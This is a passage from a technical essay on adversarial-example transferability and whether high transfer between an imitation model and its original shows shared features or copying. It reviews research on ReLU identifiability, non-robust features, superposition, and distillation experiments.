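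A defender of the argument can reply that ordinary networks have much less freedom than these examples suggest. Many use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at folds, and each fold marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off.

The smallest case has one input and one neuron: f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x − 1). Its graph stays at zero until x = 1 and then rises with slope 2. The graph shows that the neuron switches on at x = 1 and that its incoming and outgoing weights multiply to 2, but not whether those weights are 1 and 2 or 2 and 1, because ReLU(2x − 2) has the same graph. In every ReLU network, neurons can be rescaled this way, and neurons within a layer can be swapped, without changing the function.

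Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that the functions of some networks fix their weights up to reordering and rescaling. They constructed such a network for every architecture that has one output, at least two neurons in every hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before. Almost any other network of the same architecture that computes the same function, even if only within a limited region of inputs, must have the same weights in this sense.

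The proof uses the folds that neurons create in the input space. A first-layer neuron creates a straight fold across the whole space, while a deeper neuron's fold can bend where it crosses a fold from an earlier layer. With enough crossings, the proof can use the pattern of bends to identify each fold's layer and then derive the weights.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used the same geometry to recover a network from its outputs. Their method queries the network along straight lines to find the points where the slope changes, fits the folds through those points, and calculates the weights from how the folds bend. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three or four layers very accurately, including networks trained on MNIST digits. In two-layer networks it also recovered most of the second layer.

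Rolnick and Körding also describe networks that their method can't fully recover. Suppose a neuron in the second layer is active only when a certain neuron in the first layer is off. A small change to the weight between them never affects the output, so querying the network can't determine that weight's exact value. Randomly chosen weights produce such networks with a probability above zero.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the positive result to every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures includes networks whose function determines their weights, and this remains true after any sufficiently small change to the weights. The paper also shows that there are networks with no redundant neurons whose function only partly determines their weights. These are existence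 results, so they don't establish how often ordinary training produces each kind of network.

The theorems are compatible with the pair A and B because a ReLU layer can't produce every rotated representation. In the worked example, B represents the input as (2, −1), but a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number. B therefore needs an architecture that can apply the rotation, such as one with an extra linear layer before the output.

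A related theorem covers the many classifiers and language models that score each label by multiplying the last representation of the input by a vector for that label, whatever their hidden layers look like. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, explain that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input and label, an invertible matrix relates their last representations. Q in the theorem of Gupta and colleagues can likewise be any invertible matrix.

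The result requires the two representations to have the same number of dimensions, and the label vectors to span all of them, so there must be more labels than dimensions. Language models usually have enough labels. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) and has far fewer dimensions. A digit classifier with 512 dimensions has too few labels, since it has only ten.

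The reply is partly right, because if two models agreed on every input, their last representations would often have to contain the same information, and in some ReLU networks all the weights would have to match.

### Why adversarial examples cannot establish equality

The reply holds only if the two models agree on every input, at least within some region, and a transfer test usually shows that they don't. An adversarial example that fools the imitator but not the original is an input on which the two models disagree. In the local translation experiment by Wallace and colleagues, most of the imitator's examples failed to fool the original.

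Even a perfect score would not be enough, because networks can differ between the tested inputs. Consider three ReLU neurons that together compute

ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.7)

This function is zero everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.7, where it rises to 0.1 and falls again. Adding the neurons that compute it to a network changes the network's output only within that interval, so a test with no inputs there can't detect them. Any finite set of test inputs leaves a gap where a narrower bump would fit.

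Statistics can put an upper bound on how often two models disagree, but only for inputs like those tested. If 1,000 randomly chosen examples from one attack all transfer, it is reasonable to conclude that fewer than about 0.3% of that attack's examples would fail. This gives little evidence about inputs the attack would never produce. Klabunde and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary test sets, where two models may agree because the inputs are easy and then diverge on unfamiliar ones.

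The method of Rolnick and Körding recovers weights from a finite number of queries, but it has three advantages over a transfer test. It chooses new queries based on earlier answers, it receives exact numerical outputs, and it can assume that the unknown model is a suitable ReLU network. It fails when noise is added to the outputs. A transfer test usually records only labels, and many different classifiers can produce the same labels. For instance, doubling all of a classifier's scores changes its probabilities but none of its labels.

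### When two models nearly agree

Since imitators never match their originals exactly, a theorem that assumed only near-agreement would be more useful. Whether such a theorem exists depends on the measure of agreement. Distillation usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two models' log-probabilities for each label and weights each difference by the original's probability for that label. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to zero while no matrix comes close to converting one's last representation into the other's.

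This is possible because KL divergence gives very little weight to very improbable labels. Suppose one model gives three labels scores of 20, 5 and 0, and another gives them 20, 0 and 5. Both models assign almost all the probability to the first label, so the KL divergence is only about 0.0000015. But they rank the other two labels in opposite orders, with a gap of five points in each model. Across many inputs, such differences can add up to a very differently arranged representation.

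Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) showed in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two models' scores (logits) are close enough on average, their last representations must be nearly linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence ensures close scores only if no label's probability is too near zero, and even then the guarantee is weak. With 1,000 labels, the average squared distance between the scores could be 190,000 times the KL divergence or more and still satisfy the bound.

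In the same paper, the researchers tested this by training some imitators to minimise KL divergence and others to match scores, on synthetic data and on CIFAR-100. They then measured how closely a linear transformation could relate each imitator's last representation to the original's, and the fit was closer for the imitators that matched scores. On another set of images, they checked whether a linear classifier could read recognisable concepts from an imitator's last representation. The classifier's accuracy was extremely low for the imitator that had minimised KL divergence, while matching scores preserved the original's concepts much better. An imitator can therefore match the original's predictions without keeping the linear structure of the original's representation. Attackers who receive only labels have even less information about the original's scores.

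### What experience has to supply

A high transfer rate does not logically imply shared features. It can still be evidence of them if ordinarily trained networks tend to share features whenever they share adversarial examples. Researchers would have to establish by experiment that training produces this tendency.

Some findings give reason to expect a regularity of this kind. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, a network could resist noise in its inputs and still have an almost arbitrary representation, but resistance to noise in its weights forced the representation to reflect the task. Their simulations showed the same pattern in nonlinear networks. If ordinary training favours networks that tolerate small errors in their weights, it may also push separately trained networks towards similar representations. In synthetic experiments from 2025, Nielsen and colleagues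 found that wider networks had more similar outputs and representations. But they also found networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed similarly well and had quite different representations, so the tendency has exceptions even among ordinary classifiers.

The strength of the inductive argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose that 90% of model pairs that share a feature have a transfer rate above 50%, and that we initially consider sharing as likely as not. If 60% of pairs that don't share the feature also have a transfer rate above 50%, observing such a rate raises the probability of sharing only from 50% to 60%. If only 5% do, the probability rises to about 95%.

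## Why independently trained models are fooled by the same inputs

In experiments, models that never learned from one another share many adversarial examples. This bears on premise 3, the claim that adversarial examples would seldom fool a model without the features they exploit. The several explanations for this sharing differ in how much of the argument they leave intact.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

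In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues divided 50,000 MNIST digits into five sets with no images in common. They trained five kinds of classifier on each set and altered 10,000 test images to fool each of the 25 models. At ε = 0.3, neural networks misclassified at least 49% of the images altered to fool another neural network.

In a second experiment, they trained one classifier of each kind on all 50,000 images and tested how well adversarial examples transferred between kinds. A support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples, misclassified 91.43% of the examples crafted on a logistic regression. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. The neural network misclassified far fewer, between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source of the examples. Differences in the size of the changes may explain part of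 that range, since the attack on decision trees altered images by about 1% on average and the other attacks by about 11.5%.

A decision tree and a logistic regression classify images of digits very differently. The regression computes a weighted sum of all the pixels for each digit. The tree checks one pixel at a time, such as whether a pixel near the centre is brighter than 0.2, and each result determines the next check, until it reaches a label. It has no weights, gradients or layers, so no part of it could be a rotated copy of something in the regression. But both models can depend on the same property of the image. The centre is usually dark in a 0 and bright in a 1, so an attack that brightens the centre of a 0 could mislead both.

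The tree might fail even without that much in common. At ε = 0.25, the attack moves each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Suppose the tree checks ten pixels before assigning a label, and the attack has an independent 20% chance of pushing each one across its threshold. The chance that at least one result flips is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and a single flip sends the image down a different branch. Some branches lead to the same label, but a tree could still get most of the altered images wrong without relying on anything the regression relies on.

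In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) crafted adversarial examples on one MNIST network and tested them on two groups of models. The first was 100 networks with the same architecture and training images, which differed only in their random starting weights. The second was 100 random forests, each a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. The average example fooled 8% of the networks and 74% of the forests. If transfer measured shared features, the networks should have been fooled far more often than the forests. It seems more likely that the forests were easier to fool.

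The 8% is also far below the 49% that Papernot and colleagues found between digit networks trained on separate images. Katzir and Elovici used an attack that stays very close to the first network's decision boundary, while the gradient sign method at ε = 0.3 usually goes well past it. The choice of attack probably accounts for most of the difference.

### Features that come from the data

The best-known explanation of transfer is that separately trained models learn the same features because the data contain them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. People don't notice these patterns, but training favours anything that predicts the label, so two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the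 same ones. An attack that reverses such a pattern then misleads both networks.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Suppose a fur texture that helps to tell dogs from cats has an average of 0.8. If the permitted changes can shift its value by at most 0.3, the average stays at or above 0.5 and the texture is robustly useful. If they can shift it by 1.5, the average falls to −0.7 and the texture tends to indicate the wrong animal. A feature in this sense is a property of the data, and a given model may or may not use it.

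To test whether adversarial changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, for example by always taking the next class on the list.
3. Change the image slightly, so that the classifier gives it the target label.
4. Store the changed image with the target as its label.

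A picture that still plainly shows a dog might now have the label "frog". The researchers trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data.

The visible content of the images can't explain this result. A classifier that had learned only from what people can see would have labelled the test dogs as frogs and scored close to zero. The tiny changes must therefore have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of frogs. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random, so that the visible content was uninformative instead of misleading, accuracy rose to 63.3%. Visible features may account for a little of that accuracy, because the changes can slightly strengthen them too.

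To examine transfer, they used the same training set, whose images they had altered using a network called ResNet-50. They trained five architectures on these mislabelled images and tested each on ordinary photographs. They also trained the same five architectures normally and measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often. This would be expected if both results depend on how readily an architecture learns the non-robust features that ResNet-50 uses. However, five architectures are weak evidence of a trend, and general similarity to ResNet-50 could have raised both measures.

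If this account is right, transfer does depend on shared features, but an imitator could have learned them from similar photographs with true labels.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objected that the experiment is itself a form of imitation. The first classifier produced the labels in the new training set, so a network trained on them may be recovering that classifier. Wallace showed that the adversarial changes weren't necessary. A network trained briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, labelled its own 50,000 training images, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a second network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits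 correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that Wallace's result supports their view. The effect occurs between different architectures, so the second network can't be recovering the first one's weights, and they concluded that it must be learning the first one's features. Wallace has a point, because the mislabelled training set can't fully separate features that any network would find in photographs from features that one network passed on to another. But the final test used new photographs with true labels, and a pattern that helps there must exist in the data, however the network learned it.

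Similar training data alone may not be enough for models to be fooled by the same inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from a network trained with labels. They then used images containing only those features to train networks by three methods that need no labels, such as learning to fill in hidden patches of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the worst-performing method reached only 31% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary images. When the images contained only robust features, every method reached at least 79% of its accuracy with ordinary images.

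Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. They transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training method, not real features of the images, though this depends partly on how "real features" are defined. The transfer results suggest that two models share these features when both their training data and their training objectives are similar.

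### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Some adversarial examples seem to use no feature of the data at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make them on purpose. Nakkiran trained one network to attack and ten more on the same CIFAR-10 images, each from different starting weights, then changed each image to minimise

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

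Here f is the network under attack, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, fᵢ are the ten other networks, and y is the true label. The first term pushes f towards predicting t, and the second keeps the other ten predicting y. The table compares this attack with an ordinary one, with pixel changes of at most 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the chosen wrong label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
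| Newly trained network gives the same wrong label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the mislabelled set | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy if the shifted labels count as correct | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The newly trained network was not one of the ten, so the examples failed even on networks that the attack had not taken into account. A new classifier trained on them also learned almost nothing about the target classes. It learned what the pictures visibly showed, with the labels shifted by one, so it mislabeled most test images.

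Models can also be vulnerable when the data have no fragile patterns. In another of Nakkiran's examples, every image is all black or all white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the black images from the white ones even after changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 trained until it also reproduced the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of only 0.01. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so its vulnerability came from overfitting.

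These results refute the idea that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed this, and their paper does allow for other causes. Their main finding still stands, because ordinary attacks do produce images that a new classifier can learn from. The results also seem to strengthen the link between features and transfer, since the examples that didn't transfer were the ones a new classifier couldn't learn from. When Ilyas and colleagues added Nakkiran's training set to their comparison of architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

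The second term of Nakkiran's formula rewards any change that makes the other ten networks more confident in the true label. Such a change may add non-robust dog features to a dog picture as well as leave out frog features. The added dog features would also help a classifier trained on the result learn the shifted labels, so the 2.5% would not prove that the target's features were absent.

An adversarial example can fool an imitation model through an accident of that model's weights, so success on the imitator alone doesn't show that the example uses a feature. But examples that rely on such accidents rarely work on other models. Examples that do transfer are therefore more likely to use features that the models share, at least when the models are ordinary networks and the changes to the input are small.

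Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each type is. They measured how much each adversarial example for one network changed the average output of four others, which differed from the first only in their starting weights. If the average hardly changed, they counted the example as a "bug" of the attacked network. This comes close to defining a bug as an example that doesn't transfer, so they also ran a test that used only the attacked network. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, as they had done with the training images. A pattern that predicts the label in real photographs should survive a small crop, but an accident of the weights might not. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, whereas the network returned to the true label 85.7% of the time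 on examples made by Nakkiran's method.

When the changes to the input were very small, a sizable share of the successful adversarial examples were bugs, but beyond a certain size most successful examples altered features of the data. A transfer test that uses the smallest possible changes may therefore underestimate what two models share.

### Interference between features

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. Many networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, for example, sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes using a representation of 512 numbers, so the directions that stand for the classes can't all be at right angles. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a change in one feature also changes how the network reads others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They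 Are Superposition*, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that adversarial attacks exploit this interference.

Suppose an input contains some amount of evidence for each of three classes, A, B and C, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. Two networks each store this evidence in a representation of two numbers. In both networks, each unit of evidence for A moves the representation by (1, 0), and each unit for B moves it by (0, 1). Class C has to share this space. Its direction in network 1 is (−0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with B and opposes A. In network 2 it is (0.6, −0.8), which overlaps with A and opposes B. Both networks score a class by taking the dot product of the representation with that class's direction.

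| | Evidence for A, B, C | Scores in network 1 | Scores in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.04 (A) | 0.60, 0.50, −0.04 (A) |
| Altered input | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.14 (B) | 0.66, 0.42, 0.06 (A) |

The attack adds a little evidence for C, which in network 1 raises B's score and lowers A's. Network 1 therefore outputs B, even though the input still has the most evidence for A. In network 2, the same change increases the correct class's lead. The example doesn't transfer, even though both networks represent the same three features, because the features overlap differently in each network. A rotated copy of network 1 would have the same overlaps as the original and share all of its adversarial examples.

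Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task, with seven classes in two dimensions. They varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data, and compared networks that started from different random weights. When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks arranged the seven directions differently, and 5% of adversarial examples transferred. When evidence came in pairs of classes, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to occur together, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

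All of these networks represented the same seven classes, so the rise in transfer rate from 5% to 98% came from how they arranged those classes. In this toy task, a high transfer rate is good evidence of similar internal geometry, which the networks learned from the data without any imitation.

Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that are trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when each feature occurs rarely, so the researchers could control how crowded the 20 dimensions were by changing how often the features occurred. More crowded networks were easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples made the networks less crowded.

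Gorton and Lewis could test only how resistance to attack affects superposition in a real network, not the reverse, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition directly. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained to resist attacks of different strengths, using sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's representation from a small number of active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more resistant networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but they acknowledge that the measure is indirect and that adversarial examples may have other causes.

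Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and looked for interference. One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between class directions. With ten classes in two dimensions, the predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89. The overlaps were also similar in networks with different starting weights (correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10), which supports the claim that similar data lead to similar interference.

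The effect was much weaker with ten dimensions for ten classes, where the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.16, compared with 0.89 for the two-dimensional layer. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. Networks without a narrow layer did show strong interference when a common training penalty on large weights was high enough, because the penalty left them using only a few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. Their evidence that matching interference raises the transfer rate comes from the toy task.

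The two explanations differ on what an attack changes. In the first, the attack gives a picture of a dog a faint pattern that real frogs have. In the second, the changes may involve features of ships and horses, which matter only because their directions overlap with the ones under attack. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the mislabelled training set fits their account too, because the changes still combine parts of the network that are useful for real images. In either case, separately trained networks become alike because they learn from similar data.

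Networks can compute similar features but store them in different coordinates. Gupta and colleagues tested ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the input transferred between the networks, but attacks on the representation did not, except sometimes those on the first layer.

### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Even with identical training data and architecture, chance has a large influence on which examples transfer. Katzir and Elovici trained 102 copies of the image network VGG19 on CIFAR-10, again differing only in their starting weights. They used two of the networks to craft adversarial examples and the other 100 as targets. The examples came in pairs, one from each crafting network, made from the same photograph with the same attack settings. Both members of a pair had the same outcome on a target 80% of the time in the untargeted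 test and 82% of the time in the targeted one.

Two networks with the same data, architecture and training procedure can still produce quite different sets of transferable examples. Their examples often have the same result against a target, but in most of those cases both fail. If two crafting networks each succeeded independently 10% of the time, their outcomes would still match 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). When Katzir and Elovici left out the examples that fooled no target, agreement dropped to 27% in the untargeted test and 14% in the targeted one.

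Transfer also depends on the choice of photograph. In a related experiment with one crafting network, the average example fooled 36% of the VGG19 targets, and 23% of the targets gave the same wrong label as the crafting network. Some photographs had high transfer rates however the attack altered them, while most had low ones. The pattern was clearer in the MNIST experiment, where transfer rates for examples made from the same digit had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, compared with 18 points across all the examples. A test's transfer rate therefore depends partly on how many easily misclassified images it includes.

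### What a baseline has to match

A raw transfer rate is weak evidence of imitation when unrelated models can reach the same rate. Papernot and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks on separate images and found a transfer rate of at least 49% between every pair, so a 50% rate between an original and a suspected imitator would not be unusual under the same attack. A more useful measure is excess transfer, the imitator's rate minus the rate for a reference model trained on true labels. Suppose 60% of the examples crafted on an imitator fool the original. The excess is 5 percentage points if 55% of the examples crafted on a reference model also fool it, and 50 points if only 10% do.

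The result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. Li and colleagues' findings suggest that it should have the same training objective as the imitator, since a model trained without labels might share few adversarial examples with the original for that reason alone. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that, for one attack, transfer depended most on whether the two detectors had the same underlying architecture. For another, pretraining and training data mattered more. A reference model that matches the imitator in architecture but not in pretraining could therefore give a fair baseline for the first attack and a misleading one for the second.

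One reference model isn't enough, because starting weights affect the transfer rate so much. If ten reference models have rates between 40% and 62%, an imitator's rate of 60% is within the normal range, even if it is well above the average. The test should also use the same photographs for every model, and only those that all the models classify correctly before the attack.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) points out that studies of transfer often allow changes of 16/255 to each pixel. Changes that large can damage an image enough to cause errors in many models, whether or not the models share a weakness. Comparison with a reference model removes some of this effect, since the damage should raise the reference model's error rate too. But if both error rates approach 100%, the comparison can't show an excess.

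Wang and colleagues recommend changes of at most 4/255 for untargeted tests. They also use targeted tests at 16/255, because general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. Combining targeted tests with the 4/255 limit was too strict, and most attacks almost never succeeded. Since Crawford and colleagues found more bugs among examples with very small changes, a study that reports results at several sizes is more informative than one that reports only one.

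A laboratory that trains all the models itself can meet these conditions, but a company that suspects a rival of copying usually doesn't know the rival's training data, architecture or pretraining, so it has to guess what a fair reference model would be. If its reference models resemble the original less than an honest competitor's model would, the baseline will be too low, and similarity that came from the data will look like copying.

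## Whether imitation raises transfer above the level of independent models

Researchers who train the original, the imitator and the reference model can measure excess transfer directly. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) did this with networks trained on ImageNet in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*. They altered 5,000 test photographs to fool an original, using five small steps of the gradient sign method. About 85% of the altered photographs fooled it, and they tested only those on other networks. This measured transfer from the original to the imitator, whereas an imitation attack uses transfer from the imitator to the original.

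The reference models had the same architecture as the imitators and learned from true labels alone. The imitators learned from true labels plus one of three additional targets:

- output matching, in which the imitator copies the original's class probabilities, softened at a temperature of 4
- layer matching, in which it copies the original's representation at one intermediate layer, after a learned transformation that makes the dimensions fit
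- contrastive matching, in which its last hidden representation of a photograph has to resemble the original's representation of that photograph more than the original's representations of photographs from other classes

The table shows how often the original's successful examples fooled each model, with the excess over the reference model in brackets. The last three rows come from a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100.

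| Original → imitator | Reference model | Output matching | Layer matching | Contrastive matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 52.0% (+7.8) | 48.3% (+4.2) | 50.5% (+6.3) |
| VGG19 → VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% (+7.5) | 79.8% (+17.5) | 70.5% (+8.2) |
| VGG19 → ResNet-18 | 36.2% | 43.0% (+6.8) | 47.7% (+11.5) | 49.0% (+12.8) |
| Vision transformer → ResNet-18 | 21.9% | 21.6% (−0.4) | 23.3% (+1.4) | 23.5% (+1.5) |
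| WideResNet → ShuffleNet | 31.2% | 48.6% (+17.4) | 62.6% (+31.4) | 49.4% (+18.2) |
| VGG13 → VGG8 | 42.4% | 51.9% (+9.5) | 49.8% (+7.4) | 54.7% (+12.3) |
| ResNet-50 → MobileNetV2 | 36.6% | 43.3% (+6.8) | 43.9% (+7.3) | 46.1% (+9.5) |

Every network in the table is convolutional except the vision transformer. Imitation raised transfer in all 18 comparisons between convolutional networks, by a median of about 9 percentage points, and all but one of the increases lay between 4 and 18 points. The ImageNet figures are averages of only two training runs, which mostly agreed to within a point, although the 52.0% figure has an error of ±2.4.

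Most of the ImageNet imitators were slightly more accurate than their reference models, by up to 0.9 points. To check whether this affected transfer, Ojha and colleagues picked ResNet-18 imitators that were no more accurate than the reference model. The original's adversarial examples still fooled these imitators more often than they fooled the reference model.

Architecture had a larger effect than imitation. VGG19's examples fooled a reference VGG11 62.3% of the time but a reference ResNet-18 only 36.2% of the time. ResNet-18 models that had learned from VGG19 were fooled only 43% to 49% of the time. Someone who compared these rates without knowing the architectures would suspect the independent VGG11 of imitating VGG19 and wrongly clear the ResNet-18 imitators.

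### Examples from an unrelated network

Imitation might make a network easier to fool with adversarial examples from any source. To test this, Ojha and colleagues crafted examples on a separately trained ResNet-18 and tried them on the VGG11 models from the table. These examples fooled the reference VGG11 69.0% of the time and the imitators 70.5% to 70.7%. The difference was under 2 points, compared with 7 to 17 points for examples from VGG19, the network the imitators had copied. So most of the excess transfer was specific to the original, at least for the one pair the researchers checked this way.

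In the same figures, the raw transfer rates alone don't show which network the imitator learned from. The output-matching VGG11 misclassified 69.7% of the examples from its own original and 70.5% of those from the unrelated network. The reference model's rates were 62.3% and 69.0%, so the imitator exceeded it by 7.4 percentage points on the original's examples but by only 1.5 on the unrelated network's. The same comparison, applied to individual images, is used to select conferrable examples, which fool an original and its imitators but not reference models.

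### Distance to the decision boundary

Ojha and colleagues explain the excess transfer geometrically. A label shows which side of the original's decision boundary an input is on. A probability also roughly indicates the input's distance from the boundary, and enough of these distances determine where the boundary lies.

The argument is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose the original computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and answers "yes" when it is positive. The inputs (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0) have scores of 8, 6 and −5. Dividing the absolute values of these scores by 5, the length of the weight vector (3, 4), gives the inputs' distances from the boundary, which are 1.6, 1.2 and 1. A model trained only on the labels "yes", "yes" and "no" could learn the rule "yes if x₂ is above 0.5", which fits all three. A linear model that has to match the scores must satisfy three equations in three unknowns,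 and the only solution is the original's coefficients, 3, 4 and −5.

An attacker can fool the original by moving (1, 2) to (0.25, 1), where its score is −0.25. The model that matched the scores makes the same mistake, while the model trained on labels still outputs "yes". With m inputs instead of two, m + 1 suitably varied examples are enough to recover the original.

Deep networks have no such guarantee, so Ojha and colleagues measured how closely the boundaries matched in small digit classifiers. They drew planes through random sets of three test images and compared the regions that two models assigned to each digit, with an overlap of 1 meaning identical regions. On ordinary digits, output matching raised the imitator's overlap with the original from 0.91 to 0.93. On digits with coloured backgrounds, which the original had trained on but the imitator had never seen, the overlap rose from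 0.42 to 0.67. The imitator's boundary had therefore moved closer to the original's even where the imitator had no training data.

This explanation does not easily account for the vision transformer. Its output probabilities reflect its decision boundary as well as any other classifier's do, yet the excess was at most 1.5 points. The imitators did learn something from the transformer, since their accuracy rose from 70.0% to between 70.4% and 70.6%. The output-matching term was not too weak either, because it had more weight relative to the true labels than in the experiment with VGG19 and ResNet-18, where the excess was 6.8 points.

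The linear argument also assumes that the imitator computes the same kind of function as the original, so that only one solution matches the original's scores. A ResNet-18 can fit a transformer's probabilities on the training photographs and still have its decision boundary in a different place. Ojha and colleagues blame the difference in architecture, and two of their other experiments are consistent with this. The transformer relied on shape much more than the reference ResNet-18 did, and imitation barely changed the ResNet-18's preference for texture. Imitating another transformer, Swin-Tiny, also made a ResNet-18 only slightly less sensitive to changes in colour.

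The geometric explanation therefore holds only if the imitator tends to fit the original's outputs in a similar way. Ojha and colleagues report no adversarial test in which both models were transformers. Such a test could show whether the mismatch in architecture prevents excess transfer or whether transformers are poor originals in general.

### Imitators that copy poorly

The excess transfer is more surprising because imitators often match their originals poorly on ordinary inputs. Stanton and colleagues trained imitators of a group of five networks, using various ways of altering the CIFAR-100 images. The best imitator agreed with the group on 86% of test images, but imitators of a different original often agreed with the group nearly as much. Most of the agreement therefore came from both models being right, and very little came from copying.

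Stanton and colleagues traced the problem to training itself. When a small network imitated another with the same architecture, it agreed with the original on only 79% of the images it was training on. Training for about 17 times as long raised this to 83%. The original's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training found that solution only from a nearby starting point. When the starting weights were a blend containing 25% of the original's final weights, the imitator still disagreed substantially with the original. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%, but an outside imitator can't start from such a blend because it doesn't have the original's weights.

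Imitation may help more when data are scarce. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found that, compared with models trained on labels, the imitators that gained the most accuracy also tended to gain the most fidelity. It suggests that agreement with the original may drive much of the improvement on small datasets.

Ojha and colleagues also found only small gains in agreement on ordinary photographs. A reference ResNet-18 agreed with VGG19 on 75.6% of them, and the imitators agreed on 76.5% to 78.4%. On VGG19's adversarial examples, the same imitators had an excess transfer of 7 to 13 points. Part of the contrast arises because agreement on ordinary photographs had less room to improve. But the imitators removed only 4% to 11% of the disagreements on ordinary photographs, compared with 11% to 20% of the failed transfers. The two measures differ slightly, since an adversarial example can fool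 an imitator into a different wrong answer from VGG19's. Still, excess transfer seems to detect imitation that an ordinary fidelity test would almost miss.

### Copying the original's mistakes

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models to separate imitation from other effects of distillation. They compared each imitator with two baselines. One was trained on true labels, with the data in a different order from the original's. The other was distilled using equal probabilities for every class in place of the original's probabilities.

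The table shows the share of test inputs on which each model disagreed with one original. It includes the imitators that relied most on the original's outputs and the empty-signal baseline that disagreed with it least.

| Task | Trained on labels | Empty signal | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet, original trained on distorted images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
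| ImageNet, smaller imitator | 26.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |
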